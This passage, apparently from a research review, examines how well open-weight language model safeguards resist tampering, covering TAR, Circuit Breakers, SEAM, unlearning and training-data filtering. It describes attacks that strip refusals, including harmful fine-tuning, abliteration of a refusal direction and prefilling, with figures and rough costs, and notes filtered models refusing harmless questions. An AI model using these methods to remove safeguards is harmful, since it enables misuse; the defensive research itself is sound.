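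Publicity for the study slightly overstated the prominence of its models. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* calls the 21 models "leading" and "most popular", but they include five research versions of a single Llama model and several models with fewer than 4 billion parameters, and much larger open-weight models lead the field today. Saad Hossain is more cautious in the same statement. He thinks available defences don't yet appear strong enough to guarantee that a public model stays safe if someone chooses to modify it.

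Few developers publish measurements like these about their own models. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no sign in public disclosures that open-weight developers were comprehensively testing what their models could do with safeguards removed. OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss, published a month later, is an exception.

### Training against simulated tampering

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, proposed the best-known defence, Tampering Attack Resistance, or TAR. It extends adversarial training from inputs to weights. The developer repeatedly fine-tunes copies of the model as an attacker would, and adjusts the original so that the attack achieves less. In the formula, the developer looks for weights θ that minimise

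λ_TR · E_{attack∈A} [ L_TR(attack(θ)) ] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attacker has fine-tuned them, and A is the set of simulated attacks. The tamper-resistance loss L_TR is high when the attacked model behaves as the attacker wants, and E averages it over the attacks. The retain loss L_retain is high when the unattacked model loses its ordinary abilities. The two λs set the balance between the two losses.

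The developer first gives the model an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training. Each round of TAR then has four steps:

1. In the inner loop, the developer copies the current weights and fine-tunes the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would. The attacks in a round can differ, for example in the data they use.
2. The developer measures L_TR on each attacked copy and calculates which small change to the copy's weights would lower it.
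3. On harmless text, the developer calculates which small change would best preserve the original model's abilities.
4. In the outer loop, the developer applies both changes to the original weights, discards the copies and starts the next round.

TAR takes a shortcut between steps 2 and 4. An exact calculation would trace how a change in the original weights carries through all 64 steps of the attack, which would take a great deal of computation. TAR instead treats the attack as a fixed shift of the weights and applies the change calculated for the copy directly to the original.

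The retain loss has two parts:

L_retain(θ) = E_x [ L_LM(θ, x) + ‖h_θ(x) − h_θ0(x)‖² ]

L_LM is the model's ordinary prediction error on a harmless text x. The second term compares h_θ(x), the model's hidden-layer activations on x, with those of θ0, the model at the start of TAR training. It penalises the model for processing harmless text differently from θ0, even if its predictions are still good.

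The choice of L_TR mattered. Earlier researchers had tried to make the attacker's own training loss as high as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the model learned to make the loss explode during the first few steps of the attack, after which the attacker recovered quickly. For dangerous knowledge, they therefore trained the attacked copy to be as uncertain as possible about what comes next, which eventually held the attacker back at every simulated step. For refusals, they used a loss that rewards the attacked copy for preferring a refusal to the harmful answer.

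The formula for adversarial training on inputs minimises the loss under the *worst* change in a set, while TAR's minimises the *average* loss over a sample of simulated attacks. Even perfect training with TAR could therefore let one attack in the set succeed, provided the others failed.

### What TAR achieved in its own tests

Tamirisa and colleagues built two versions, both from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The one they emphasise restricts weapons-related knowledge by combining TAR with unlearning, which trains a finished model to lose particular knowledge. They tested it on multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous expertise, where guessing gets 25% right. On the biosecurity questions, the undefended model scored 70.5%. The TAR model scored 28.1% before tampering and averaged 35.2% across 26 different fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. A model trained with an ordinary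 unlearning method rose from 31.2% to 64.9%.

That is a large difference, and the attacks were much longer than the 64 steps the model had trained against. But the TAR model's score on unrelated subjects fell from 67.3% to 54.7%. Some attacks still succeeded, mainly those that adjusted only a small number of parameters or used learning rates outside the training range.

The second version protects refusals, and its results were much weaker. The table shows MT-Bench conversation scores, out of 10, and the average share of harmful HarmBench requests the model answered after five fine-tuning attacks.

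| Defence | Conversation score before tampering | Harmful requests answered after tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 8.1 | 72.5% |
| Circuit Breakers | 8.0 | 84.8% |
| RepNoise | 6.2 | 74.5% |
| R2D2 | 6.0 | 78.3% |
| TAR | 6.3 | 63.9% |

TAR lowered the success rate by less than 9 points and the model's score on the conversation test by almost 2 points. R2D2 and RepNoise started from different, older models, so only Circuit Breakers is directly comparable, and it did worse than no extra defence. The paper's text gives slightly different figures from its table, including 61.7% for TAR, but the conclusions are the same.

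### Other ways to protect the weights

**Circuit Breakers**, also called representation rerouting, changes how the model represents harmful requests internally. Training pushes the activations from a harmful input to be orthogonal (at right angles) to those the original model produced for it. If later layers can no longer use the old representation, the model should be unable to continue with a harmful answer. The method was meant to stop jailbreaks, but Nasr and colleagues got past it every time with inputs alone. RepNoise uses a similar approach to defend against harmful fine-tuning, pushing the representations of harmful material towards random noise.

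**Booster** is closer to TAR because it also simulates an attack during training. It aims to weaken the effect of a harmful update on the model, but it is meant to defend against a weaker attacker than someone who holds the weights.

**Self-destructing models** take a different approach and try to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. Kuo and colleagues describe a 2025 example called SEAM. It relies on gradients, which give the direction in which a small change to the weights raises a loss fastest. Let g_harm be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and g_benign the gradient of the loss on ordinary ones. SEAM trains the model to minimise

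cos(g_harm, g_benign)

which is −1 when the two gradients point in opposite directions. An attacker who fine-tunes the model on harmful answers moves the weights a small distance η against g_harm. To a first approximation, this changes the loss on ordinary tasks by

−η (g_harm · g_benign)

If the gradients point in opposite directions, the product in brackets is negative and the whole expression is positive. Training the model to give harmful answers then makes it worse at everything else. SEAM combines this with a term that moves the model away from harmful answers, and it trains on refusals to keep the model useful.

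The approximation holds only for small steps near the released weights. After many steps the gradients may point in a very different direction, and SEAM's training can shape them only in the region it has explored. The method also assumes that the attacker trains the model on harmful answers.

### Thousands of steps or hundreds

Developers usually state a defence's strength as the number of fine-tuning steps it withstands. In an earlier preprint, Tamirisa and colleagues claimed that TAR resisted thousands of steps, based on tests that included 28 attacks and up to 5,000 steps. They claim only hundreds in the abstract published at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, and in the current preprint.

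*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) was the first independent re-test to overturn claims that safeguards survive changes to the weights. Xiangyu Qi, who had led the 2023 experiments on lost refusals, also led this study. The team tested RepNoise and the knowledge version of TAR, using the models that the original researchers had released. They chose these two defences because the developers of both had stated clearly what they were supposed to withstand, and they kept their own attacks within those limits.

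The RepNoise paper reported that the defended model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. The paper's code always presented the examples in the same order, so the attack gave the same result every time. Qi and colleagues kept the same code, data and settings but shuffled the examples, and ran the attack five times. The published result was accurate, since it was within the range they saw. But at two of the three learning rates, the worst of the five runs left the model about as harmful as an attacked Llama 2 with no defence.

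Qi and colleagues found the same problem with TAR. They repeated three of its designers' own attacks, using five random orderings for each, and the change in ordering alone was enough for some attacks to succeed. Averaging several runs hides this, and so does reporting a single run with fixed randomness. The average would be a fair measure if an attacker could try only once, but an attacker with a private copy of the model can try repeatedly and keep the best result.

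Three more small changes altered the results substantially:

- running the same attack with a different implementation of the training program
- slightly changing the settings of the attack
- changing the format of the questions put to the model afterwards

A model can appear to have lost its harmful abilities when it is only confused by one way of asking. The re-test also found side effects of the defences that the original evaluations could miss.

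Qi and colleagues credit both teams with early progress and allow that the methods may improve and may still make attacks harder for some attackers. They advise stating narrow claims and testing them hard, as manufacturers of safes already do. A safe with a TL-15 rating can withstand an expert using a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes, but the rating doesn't cover explosives.

The current TAR paper cites the re-test and thanks its researchers for discussions, which suggests that they influenced the lower number. According to a review by Casper and colleagues, cited by Hossain and colleagues, papers on tampering defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but the best defence withstands only several hundred when outside researchers test it.

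Fine-tuning steps are also cheap. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that 10,000 steps on a fairly small model cost about $200, or 2 cents a step. At that rate, the 5,000 steps of the earlier claim would cost $100, and the 500-step attacks in the current paper would cost $10. Each step costs more on a larger model, but the post's writer knew of no rigorous study of how the number of steps needed changes with model size. The answer may determine whether this line of defence is worth pursuing for the largest models.

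### Defences under a wider search

Hossain and colleagues' benchmark goes further than the 2024 re-test because it tests many defences with the same search. Five of its 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had hardened and released. Each used a different method: TAR, Circuit Breakers, an extension of Circuit Breakers called CRL, latent adversarial training, or ReFAT, which trains a model against a simulated attack on its refusals.

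CRL did no better than the undefended model against the malicious attacks, with both averaging 0.85. After harmless fine-tuning, it lowered the average score from 0.35 to 0.26. TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, the largest improvement of the five. But before any tampering, the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model and about 0.10 for guessing. About 0.08 of the loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest came from wrong answers.

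The drop in ability changes what TAR's better safety score means. The search limits each model's loss of ability relative to its own starting point, so an attacked TAR model passed if it stayed above about 0.16 on MMLU-Pro. A successful attacker gets a model that complies with harmful requests but has little knowledge. This may count as a kind of protection, but the developer would get the same protection by releasing a much weaker model, and ordinary users would also lose that ability.

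Hossain and colleagues then made another 21 hardened models themselves by applying seven defences to each of Llama-3-8B, its instruction-trained version and Qwen3-8B. They used the settings that each defence's designers recommended.

- Four defences (Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD) left the average malicious score within 0.04 of the undefended model's on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B.
- Two (CTRL and T-Vaccine) cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from between 0.38 and 0.46 to between 0.07 and 0.09, which is no better than guessing. Even so, the attacked models still scored at least 0.70 for harmfulness.
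- TAR reduced the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models.

A model that performed no better than guessing still received a harmfulness score of 0.70. This shows a limit of the measurement, since an answer can be specific and convincing but wrong.

The benchmark also tests a weaker attack, limited to at most 64 training steps and to data of which only 2% was harmful. This addresses the possible objection that several of these defences were never meant to stop an attacker with unlimited access. The team searched for the best settings for two defences against the weaker attack, then searched again for the best attacks against the tuned defences.

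Under these conditions, hardening sometimes worked. A tuned version of Booster reduced the score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the raw Llama-3-8B. A version of TAR lowered the score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.39 to 0.22. Tuning usually reduced the loss of ability as well. With Booster on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for example, MMLU-Pro dropped by 8 points instead of 14. Under the full-strength attack, every configuration the team tried, tuned or not, scored at least 0.82.

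The weakened attack reasonably represents two real situations. In the first, a company sells fine-tuning on its own servers, where it can limit the number of steps and screen customers' data. In the second, a hospital's training data accidentally contains a few bad examples. The result on Qwen3-8B suggests that hardening could be useful in both, although it worked so much better on one model than another that it needs testing on each model it is used for. Hardening gives no protection against an attacker who has the weights, because they have no reason to stop at 64 steps or dilute the harmful data.

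A score taken at the end of an attack also doesn't measure how much work the attack needed. *TamperTest*, another benchmark, tracks a model's behaviour throughout fine-tuning and summarises it in one number, the tamper resistance integral. If a defence only delays the attacker, such a measure can show by how much.

### Tampering without any training

All of these defences prepare the model for an attacker who fine-tunes it. Two studies from 2026 asked what happens if the attacker doesn't.

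Kuo and colleagues tested two attacks. In prefilling, the attacker writes the opening words of the model's reply, exploiting a weakness that Li and colleagues found in many open models. In abliteration, the attacker edits the weights once. Earlier research had found that refusal depends largely on a single direction in the model's internal activations, a pattern that separates requests the model treats as harmful from the rest. Removing that pattern from the weights removes much of the refusal behaviour. This requires access to the weights but no further training.

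The table gives the share of harmful requests that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered before and after abliteration, on three collections of requests.

| Defence | BeaverTails | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 13% → 85% | 5% → 97% | 7% → 97% |
| SEAM | 2% → 73% | 0% → 96% | 1% → 93% |
| TAR | 5% → 26% | 4% → 62% | 29% → 33% |

In the paper's experiments, success rates against the hardened models rose to between 16% and 96%. The 16% was for TAR on a model with one billion parameters. The paper's summary gives the starting rates as below 10%, but TAR already answered 29% of HarmBench requests without any attack.

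SEAM failed against abliteration because it punishes an attacker for moving the weights along the gradient of harmful training, and abliteration involves no such training. SEAM had strengthened the model's refusals but left its harmful knowledge in place, so once abliteration removed the refusals, the model answered harmful requests almost as often as one with no special defence.

Prefilling was much less effective here, raising the success rate against SEAM from 2% to 6% on BeaverTails, and against TAR from 5% to 9%. But the researchers used the same opening for every request, and they expect that a more carefully chosen one would do better.

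They tried up to 96 variants of the edit and counted a request as answered if any variant worked, which favors the attacker. With a tenth of that effort, using variants chosen beforehand on separate requests, they still reached 85% of the full success rate on average. The edit did little damage to the models' other abilities. One pre-selected variant lowered the ordinary model's MMLU score from 68.0% to 67.0%, and the SEAM model's from 63.0% to 61.5%.

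TAR looks like the best of the three, but its MMLU score fell from 68.0% to 47.4% before any attack. Three teams, including TAR's own designers, have measured a substantial loss of ability. The paper's evidence for TAR's robustness is also inconsistent. For TAR on HarmBench, the paper reports a success rate of 33% in one table and 77% in another, for what it describes as the same search. In a later experiment with a different set-up, abliteration succeeded 83% of the time against TAR on BeaverTails, compared with 26% in the table above. I would not rely on any of these figures alone.

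The second study, *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, tested three models: Qwen3.5-9B, a 1.7-billion-parameter model with safety built into its pre-training, and a small Llama model with a self-destructing safeguard. In one attack, the researchers combined hostile standing instructions with prefilling. In another, they altered the models' internal representations to remove refusals. Safeguards meant to resist harmful fine-tuning were brittle against both attacks, and the rate of harmful answers rose substantially. The study recommends that developers test prompts, representations and weights before release, because an attacker will start with whichever is easiest to attack.

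### Training against the edit

Kuo and colleagues also proposed a remedy called abliteration-resistant tuning (ART). It has the same structure as TAR but uses a different attack in the inner loop. In each round, the developer applies the edit to the current model, measures how readily the edited copy produces harmful answers, and changes the original weights so that the copy produces them less readily. A second term trains the unedited model to keep refusing. The developer can use ART alone or on top of another defence.

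On Gemma3-1B, a small model from Google, ART cut abliteration's success rate from 93% to 49%. Adding ART to SEAM cut the rate from 80% to 64%, and adding it to TAR cut it from 76% to 55%. Most of these gains exceed the 10 to 20% mentioned in the paper's abstract, but gains against abliteration and prefilling combined were as small as 8 points. ART alone raised wrongful refusals of harmless requests from none to 11%, while adding it to TAR lowered them from 13.5% to 5%.

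The researchers then compared defences on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against both kinds of tampering. The figures are success rates on BeaverTails.

| Defence | Fine-tuning | Abliteration |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 76.6% | 99.0% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65.0% |
| TAR and ART together | 43.0% | 67.0% |

ART made no difference against fine-tuning, which it does not simulate. The combination was the most robust overall, but the model still answered 43% of harmful requests after one attack and 67% after the other. ART's designers also knew these attacks in advance. An attacker who studies a model hardened this way can look for an edit that the inner loop did not include, just as the attackers of TAR looked for fine-tuning settings that its training had missed.

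Adding more attacks to the inner loop may narrow the gap further, but each one covers only one more way of reaching knowledge that is still in the weights. Kuo and colleagues conclude that a defence that makes refusals harder to remove but leaves the harmful knowledge in place will remain open to simple attacks, and that robust safety for open-weight models will probably require removing that knowledge.

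## Can dangerous knowledge be kept out of the model instead?

If a model never learned how to do something dangerous, an attacker who removes its refusals will still get little help with it. Developers can try to make a trained model unlearn dangerous knowledge, or they can filter dangerous text out of the data before training.

### Unlearning

To make a model unlearn a subject, the developer collects a "forget" set of text about it and a "retain" set of ordinary text. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by changing the weights at each step so that the model predicts the forget set slightly worse. This tends to damage a finished model's other abilities too.

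Researchers often use Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) instead. It looks for weights θ that minimise

E_forget [ ‖h_θ(x) − c·u‖² ] + α · E_retain [ ‖h_θ(x) − h_θ0(x)‖² ]

The symbols h_θ and θ0 mean the same as in TAR's retain loss, except that the activations come from one chosen layer. The first term pushes the activations on forget-set text towards c·u, a random direction u multiplied by a constant c, so that later layers receive something close to noise. The second term preserves the activations on ordinary text, as in TAR, and α sets the balance between the two terms.

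Unlearning can bring a model's score on the unwanted subject close to chance, but the model may still have the knowledge. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internals, describes evidence that safety fine-tuning often adds a "wrapper" around abilities that the model keeps. Unlearning seems to work similarly. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) fine-tuned an RMU model on medical text, and its prediction error on medicine fell steeply almost at once. The speed of the drop suggests that fine-tuning uncovered old knowledge more than it taught new facts.

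### How "Deep Ignorance" filtered its data

Filtering avoids this problem because the weights never encode the knowledge, provided the filter catches enough of it. But filtering comes before the most expensive stage of development. Casper and colleagues point out that developers may discover a bad filter only at the end of a long training run, and that fixing it can mean repeating the run.

The best-known test is by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*. The team came from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK government's AI Security Institute. They tried to keep a model ignorant of biology that could help someone make a weapon, using harmless but related knowledge as a stand-in. Their filter had two stages:

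1. A language model extracted technical terms from about 15,000 papers on the target subject, which gave a list of 6,178 terms after checking. Any training document containing at least two of them went on to the second stage. More than 91% of documents passed without further review.
2. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, read the flagged ones and removed any that scored above a very low threshold.

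Running both stages on all the data added 0.83% to the computation needed for training. The filter was deliberately crude. On a test set that included ordinary web pages, the word list flagged 98% of the documents it was meant to catch, but those made up only 44% of everything it flagged.

The team then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. One was trained on unfiltered data. For the "strong filter" model, the team removed every document that the word list flagged, about 8% of the main training data and 9% of a smaller final set rich in scientific text. The "weak filter" model used the same filtered main data, but the team applied both stages of the filter to the final set, which removed about 5% of it. For comparison, the team also applied Circuit Breakers to the unfiltered model, with and without latent adversarial training. They left out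 TAR because it takes a lot of compute and earlier tests had found that it damaged models.

### What the filtered models still knew

O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a public test of 1,273 questions with four options each, so random guessing scores about 25%. They found that the test overstates knowledge, since always choosing the longest option scores 46%, and three language models that saw only the options scored between 50% and 55%. The team therefore dropped the 405 questions that all three had guessed correctly. They also ran a version in which the model rates each answer separately and can't compare the options.

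| Model | Multiple choice, guessable questions removed | Answers rated separately | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

Filtering barely changed general ability. The weak filter's higher average comes almost entirely from one test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. On the target subject, the filtered models did about as well as guessing when they rated each answer separately. On multiple choice, they stayed well above the 25% expected from guessing and lost only about half of the unfiltered model's advantage over it. Some of the remaining advantage may be skill at spotting likely answers, but the test can't show how much.

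Circuit Breakers did somewhat better than filtering on multiple choice and somewhat worse on the other version. So without tampering, filtering worked only about as well as a method that takes fewer resources and that a developer can apply after training.

### How much fine-tuning they resisted

When the team fine-tuned the models on biology papers from the benchmark's own collection, for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, the filtered models resisted better than the alternatives in every tampering test but one, and by more than a factor of ten compared with earlier defences. They also did not regain the missing knowledge when fine-tuned on unrelated Wikipedia text, which quickly undid the Circuit Breakers defence. That is useful for a hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own letters, because the letters can't supply the missing facts.

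Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, describe the same result less favorably, as a safeguard that up to 10,000 training steps can undo. They estimate that one such run costs about $50 in rented computing. The attack took roughly 10 processor-hours, compared with about 15,600 to train one of the 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps "is not a very large amount", since anyone able to run 100 steps can run thousands more.

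They defend filtering on the grounds that good training data is expensive. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and the team expects that collecting good training text on a truly dangerous subject would take expert help and perhaps tens of thousands of dollars. This is plausible for knowledge that few people have written down, but much less convincing where the relevant papers are public. The team also says that nobody has studied how good the data must be for such an attack to work. As a precaution, they did not publish the text that their filter removed.

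They also trained models on false statements about the subject, aiming to do more than keep them ignorant of it. This slowed later fine-tuning slightly at best, and it often raised the models' scores, perhaps because biological-sounding text helped them guess.

### Comparing methods by relearning speed

In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested unlearning and filtering against the same kind of attack. They counted how many training steps a model needed to score above 60% on WMDP-Bio at several learning rates, which set how far each step moves the weights. The table gives averages over three runs at the highest rate.

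| Model | Score before the attack | Steps to pass 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, nothing removed | 48.2% | 10 |
| ELM | 20.4% | 20 |
| RMU | 25.9% | 23 |
| Circuit Breakers | 25.1% | 23 |
| SimNPO | 33.7% | 30 |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | 33 |
| NPO | 28.2% | 46 |
| GradDiff | 22.7% | 50 |
| NPO-SAM | 27.5% | 63 |
| TAR | 29.0% | 66 |
| Deep Ignorance, strong filter | 40.8% | 126 |

The rows between the first and the last show methods applied to a finished Llama model. These methods lasted between 20 and 66 steps, while the filtered model lasted 126. This supports filtering, but the size of the filtered model's lead means little, for two reasons.

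The filtered model needed to gain only 19 points to pass 60%, while the ELM model needed 40 and still got there six times as fast. Measured in steps per point gained, filtering therefore looks far better than the last column suggests. The ELM model also started below the score expected from guessing, so part of its quick recovery may be a return to normal question-answering.

The base models also differ, which probably biases the comparison in the opposite direction. Llama-3.1-8B is a commercial model trained on far more text than the Deep Ignorance research model, whose unfiltered version scored only 52.8% on the full test when O'Brien and colleagues measured it. To pass 60%, an attacker had to teach the filtered model more than the filter had removed. The comparison needs a row for the unfiltered version under the same attack, to separate the effect of the filter from that of a weaker base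 model.

The learning rate may explain part of the gap between 126 steps here and 10,000 in the original paper. At a rate a third as high, the filtered model reached only 47.6% after 510 steps. O'Brien and colleagues used a rate between the two, and they also used their harder sets of questions.

### Does filtering still work on larger models?

Larger models learn from fewer examples, so the documents that slip past a filter might teach them more. Rathi and Radford tested this on models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. These were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they filtered out medical text instead and tried to preserve the models' knowledge of biology.

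They compared removing whole documents with removing single tokens, so that a history article with one medical sentence would lose only that sentence. For each filtered model they calculated a slowdown,

slowdown = C / C′

where C is the computation used to train the filtered model, and C′ is what an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For the largest model, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and over 7,000 with token filtering. The largest token-filtered model therefore predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computation. Both slowdowns grew with model size, the opposite of what one would fear.

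Resistance to fine-tuning was less impressive. The token-filtered model needed 13 times as many tokens of medical text as the largest RMU model to catch up with an unfiltered model, but the document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as many. All the larger models needed less fine-tuning relative to the computation used to train them. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend might reverse at larger scales, if very capable models can learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses.

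Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined the two approaches in *DETER*. They filtered out the fifth of the training data with the most medical content, then took one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents after every 50 ordinary training steps. Their table shows how many millions of tokens of medical papers an attacker needed to make each model match an unfiltered one.

| Method | 113 million parameters | 1.03 billion parameters |
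|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Token filtering | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Document filtering with gradient ascent during training | 0.39 | 2.09 |

At the larger size, undoing the combination took 20 times as much fine-tuning as undoing document filtering, and the gap grew with scale. An attacker could still undo document filtering with only 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, and the strongest defence with an amount of text equal to about 0.01% of the model's training data. These figures are far below the 305 million tokens in Deep Ignorance, but the models, subjects and measures all differ. Prediction error on medical papers may also recover partly because the model learns their style before their facts.

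Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, give the clearest figures on how much ability a model loses when dangerous data is filtered out of its training. They worked with protein models, which learn from amino acid sequences as language models learn from text and can predict how mutations affect a protein. They removed virus proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion parameters. The filtered models did worse than unfiltered ones on viruses and about as well on everything else, and the effect grew with model size. At 3 billion parameters, one measure of how well a model predicted the effects of mutations in virus proteins was 0.124 lower than without filtering, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with experiments.

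Fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored the lost performance at every model size, and cost between $47 and $79 for the largest model. The cost rose about tenfold between the models with 150 million and 650 million parameters, and larger models needed more fine-tuning even relative to their training data. Rathi and Radford had found the opposite, but they gave larger models more training data, while Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount. If the cost rose in proportion to size, a model 40 times larger than the largest one would take a few thousand dollars to restore. This is a rough estimate from one kind of model, but it suggests that scale alone will not stop a determined group from restoring the lost performance.

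### Filtering in released models

Many developers already filter dangerous material out of their training data, including Meta for Llama 3 and Google for Gemma, according to Maiwald and colleagues. In biology, the developers of Evo 2, which models DNA, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect animals and plants, and the developers of the protein model ESM3-open excluded many virus proteins. Other researchers later fine-tuned Evo 2 on the excluded genomes and improved some of the abilities that the filter was meant to limit. Nobody can say how much of the lost ability they recovered, because there is no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare against.

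O'Brien and colleagues found that the large developers who mention filtering don't say how much data they removed or explain precisely how they checked that it worked. One exception is OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues report that an implementation of filtering was ineffective in that study, and suggest that results may depend on the details of the filter.

Safety pretraining is a broader approach that removes harmful content from the training data and also shapes the data to encourage good behaviour, for example by marking toxic passages so that the model learns to distinguish them from other text. The best-known example is SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model. O'Brien and colleagues found that versions of SafeLM trained on filtered data were not consistently harder to fine-tune into harmful behaviour than unfiltered ones. Prompts containing a few examples of bad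 behaviour also made the filtered versions behave harmfully. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* found SafeLM brittle against tampering that involves no training.

### Facts can be removed more easily than skills

O'Brien and colleagues think they can explain this contrast. Scientific facts are precise, and a model learns them from a small share of its training documents, so removing those documents can leave a gap in its knowledge. Being rude or going along with a harmful request requires no special knowledge, and models can pick up these behaviours from almost any text. A model that has seen bad behaviour may even be better at recognising and avoiding it. This explanation is a hypothesis that fits a handful of experiments, most of them on small models.

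Biology is the most favourable case for filtering, but even there the boundaries are uncertain. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering whole scientific fields seems to produce durable safeguards, while filtering narrower topics does not. One possible reason is that a model can work out a missing detail from related knowledge it still has. They cite evidence that models can infer facts that no single training document states. WMDP-Bio tests only factual knowledge. Causing real harm with biology may also require practical skills, planning and tool use, which a filter for biology papers would not remove.

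Knowledge useful for cyber attacks is much harder to separate from harmless knowledge. Finding a flaw in a program takes the same understanding whether the person means to fix it or exploit it, and both tasks draw on general programming ability. A developer could remove collections of ready-made attack code from the training data, but a model that reads and writes software well would keep most of the relevant skill. Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering can limit offensive hacking without damaging defensive work.

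Filtering probably works worst against persuasion, though none of these studies tested it. It is hard to say what a developer would remove, because a model learns to write convincingly from speeches, advertisements, novels and ordinary arguments. The same skill produces a good charity appeal and a good scam letter. A filter strict enough to make a model unpersuasive would probably make it a poor writer too.

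### What supplied documents and search tools restore

Even if the facts are missing from the weights, a user can put them in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues made 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract. Circuit Breakers often prevented this, so it complements filtering. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the documents.

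O'Brien and colleagues argue that this matters less than it seems, because a person who can find the right document could read it themselves. That is fair for their test, in which the abstract contained the answer. It is less reassuring if the model searches hundreds of papers, explains them to someone without training, and combines them into a plan. Their experiment didn't measure that kind of help, and better models are likely to give more of it.

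According to Rathi and Radford, a model that has to work out a dangerous subject from supplied documents must do much of its reasoning in writing, which gives monitoring software more to detect. This helps only when someone other than the user hosts the model.

### What filtering takes from legitimate users

Filtering removes knowledge for all users, including doctors and vaccine researchers. A random sample of the Deep Ignorance word list includes "inactivated vaccine", "microcephaly" and "immunosuppressive therapies", and the strong filter removed any document containing at least two listed terms. General tests showed little damage, but the test of ordinary biology covered only school and college topics. It left out virology and medical genetics because they overlap with the filtered material, so the loss to virologists is largely unmeasured.

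Removing medical knowledge from a model can also weaken its knowledge of biology. Rathi and Radford found that filtering medical tokens caused a small loss in biology and none in unrelated subjects. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, suppressing medicine raised the error by 4.09 on medical questions, 0.59 on biology questions and 0.16 on general ones.

A model that lacks knowledge can also give bad answers instead of admitting ignorance. One of Rathi and Radford's filtered models wrote that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Further training can help filtered models refuse instead. Models trained with token removal learned to refuse medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered model, without refusing ordinary requests more often. But the model trained with document filtering refused harmless questions almost as often as medical ones.

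Whoever controls the training data also decides what counts as dangerous. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could misuse safety techniques, points out that filters for dangerous knowledge can also remove politically unwelcome information. It also notes that someone who manipulates public data could influence other developers' models without those developers knowing. Filtering is attractive for weapons knowledge because it is effective, but its effectiveness also makes this misuse harder to reverse than a refusal would be.

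A hospital can make up for some of the loss by giving the model the medical documents it needs, because the model can answer questions from text it is given. For closed models, Rathi and Radford suggest a filtered version for the public and a fully capable one for trusted users. Maiwald and colleagues describe a way to produce both from a single training run by steering dangerous knowledge into a small part of the model that the developer can remove. A developer who publishes weights can use that technique to make the public version, but has to keep the full version private.

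## Has perfect security been proved impossible?

Attackers have got past nearly every defence described so far, but that doesn't prove a secure downloadable model is impossible. Four arguments come closest to proving it, though all of them rest on assumptions that limit what they rule out. Two are about people who hold the weights. The other two are about what a user can extract through a model's inputs and outputs, so they also apply to hosted models.

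### The retraining argument

This argument needs no mathematics:

1. Whoever holds a model's weights can set them to any values, including values that owe nothing to the originals.
2. Given enough data and computing power, training can produce a model with the harmful ability.
3. A safeguard built into the weights cannot affect a training run that throws those weights away.

Someone with enough data and computing power can therefore always get a harmful model, and defeating a safeguard never has to take more of these resources than training a comparable model without one. If another developer has already released a comparable model with weak safeguards, this maximum is lower, because the attacker can start from that model.

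Researchers who design safeguards accept this and leave such attackers out of the threats they try to stop. Tamirisa and colleagues assume that nobody will use a significant fraction of the original training compute on tampering, since anyone who could do so could train their own model. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024), an early attempt to define what a defence must achieve, leaves people who can train from scratch to "compute governance", meaning controls on access to large amounts of computing power. *Beyond User-Side Defenses* (2026), a study of image generators, sets aside a related attack, in which someone trains a replacement model on the released model's outputs. It states that no defence in the weights can withstand this attack in principle.

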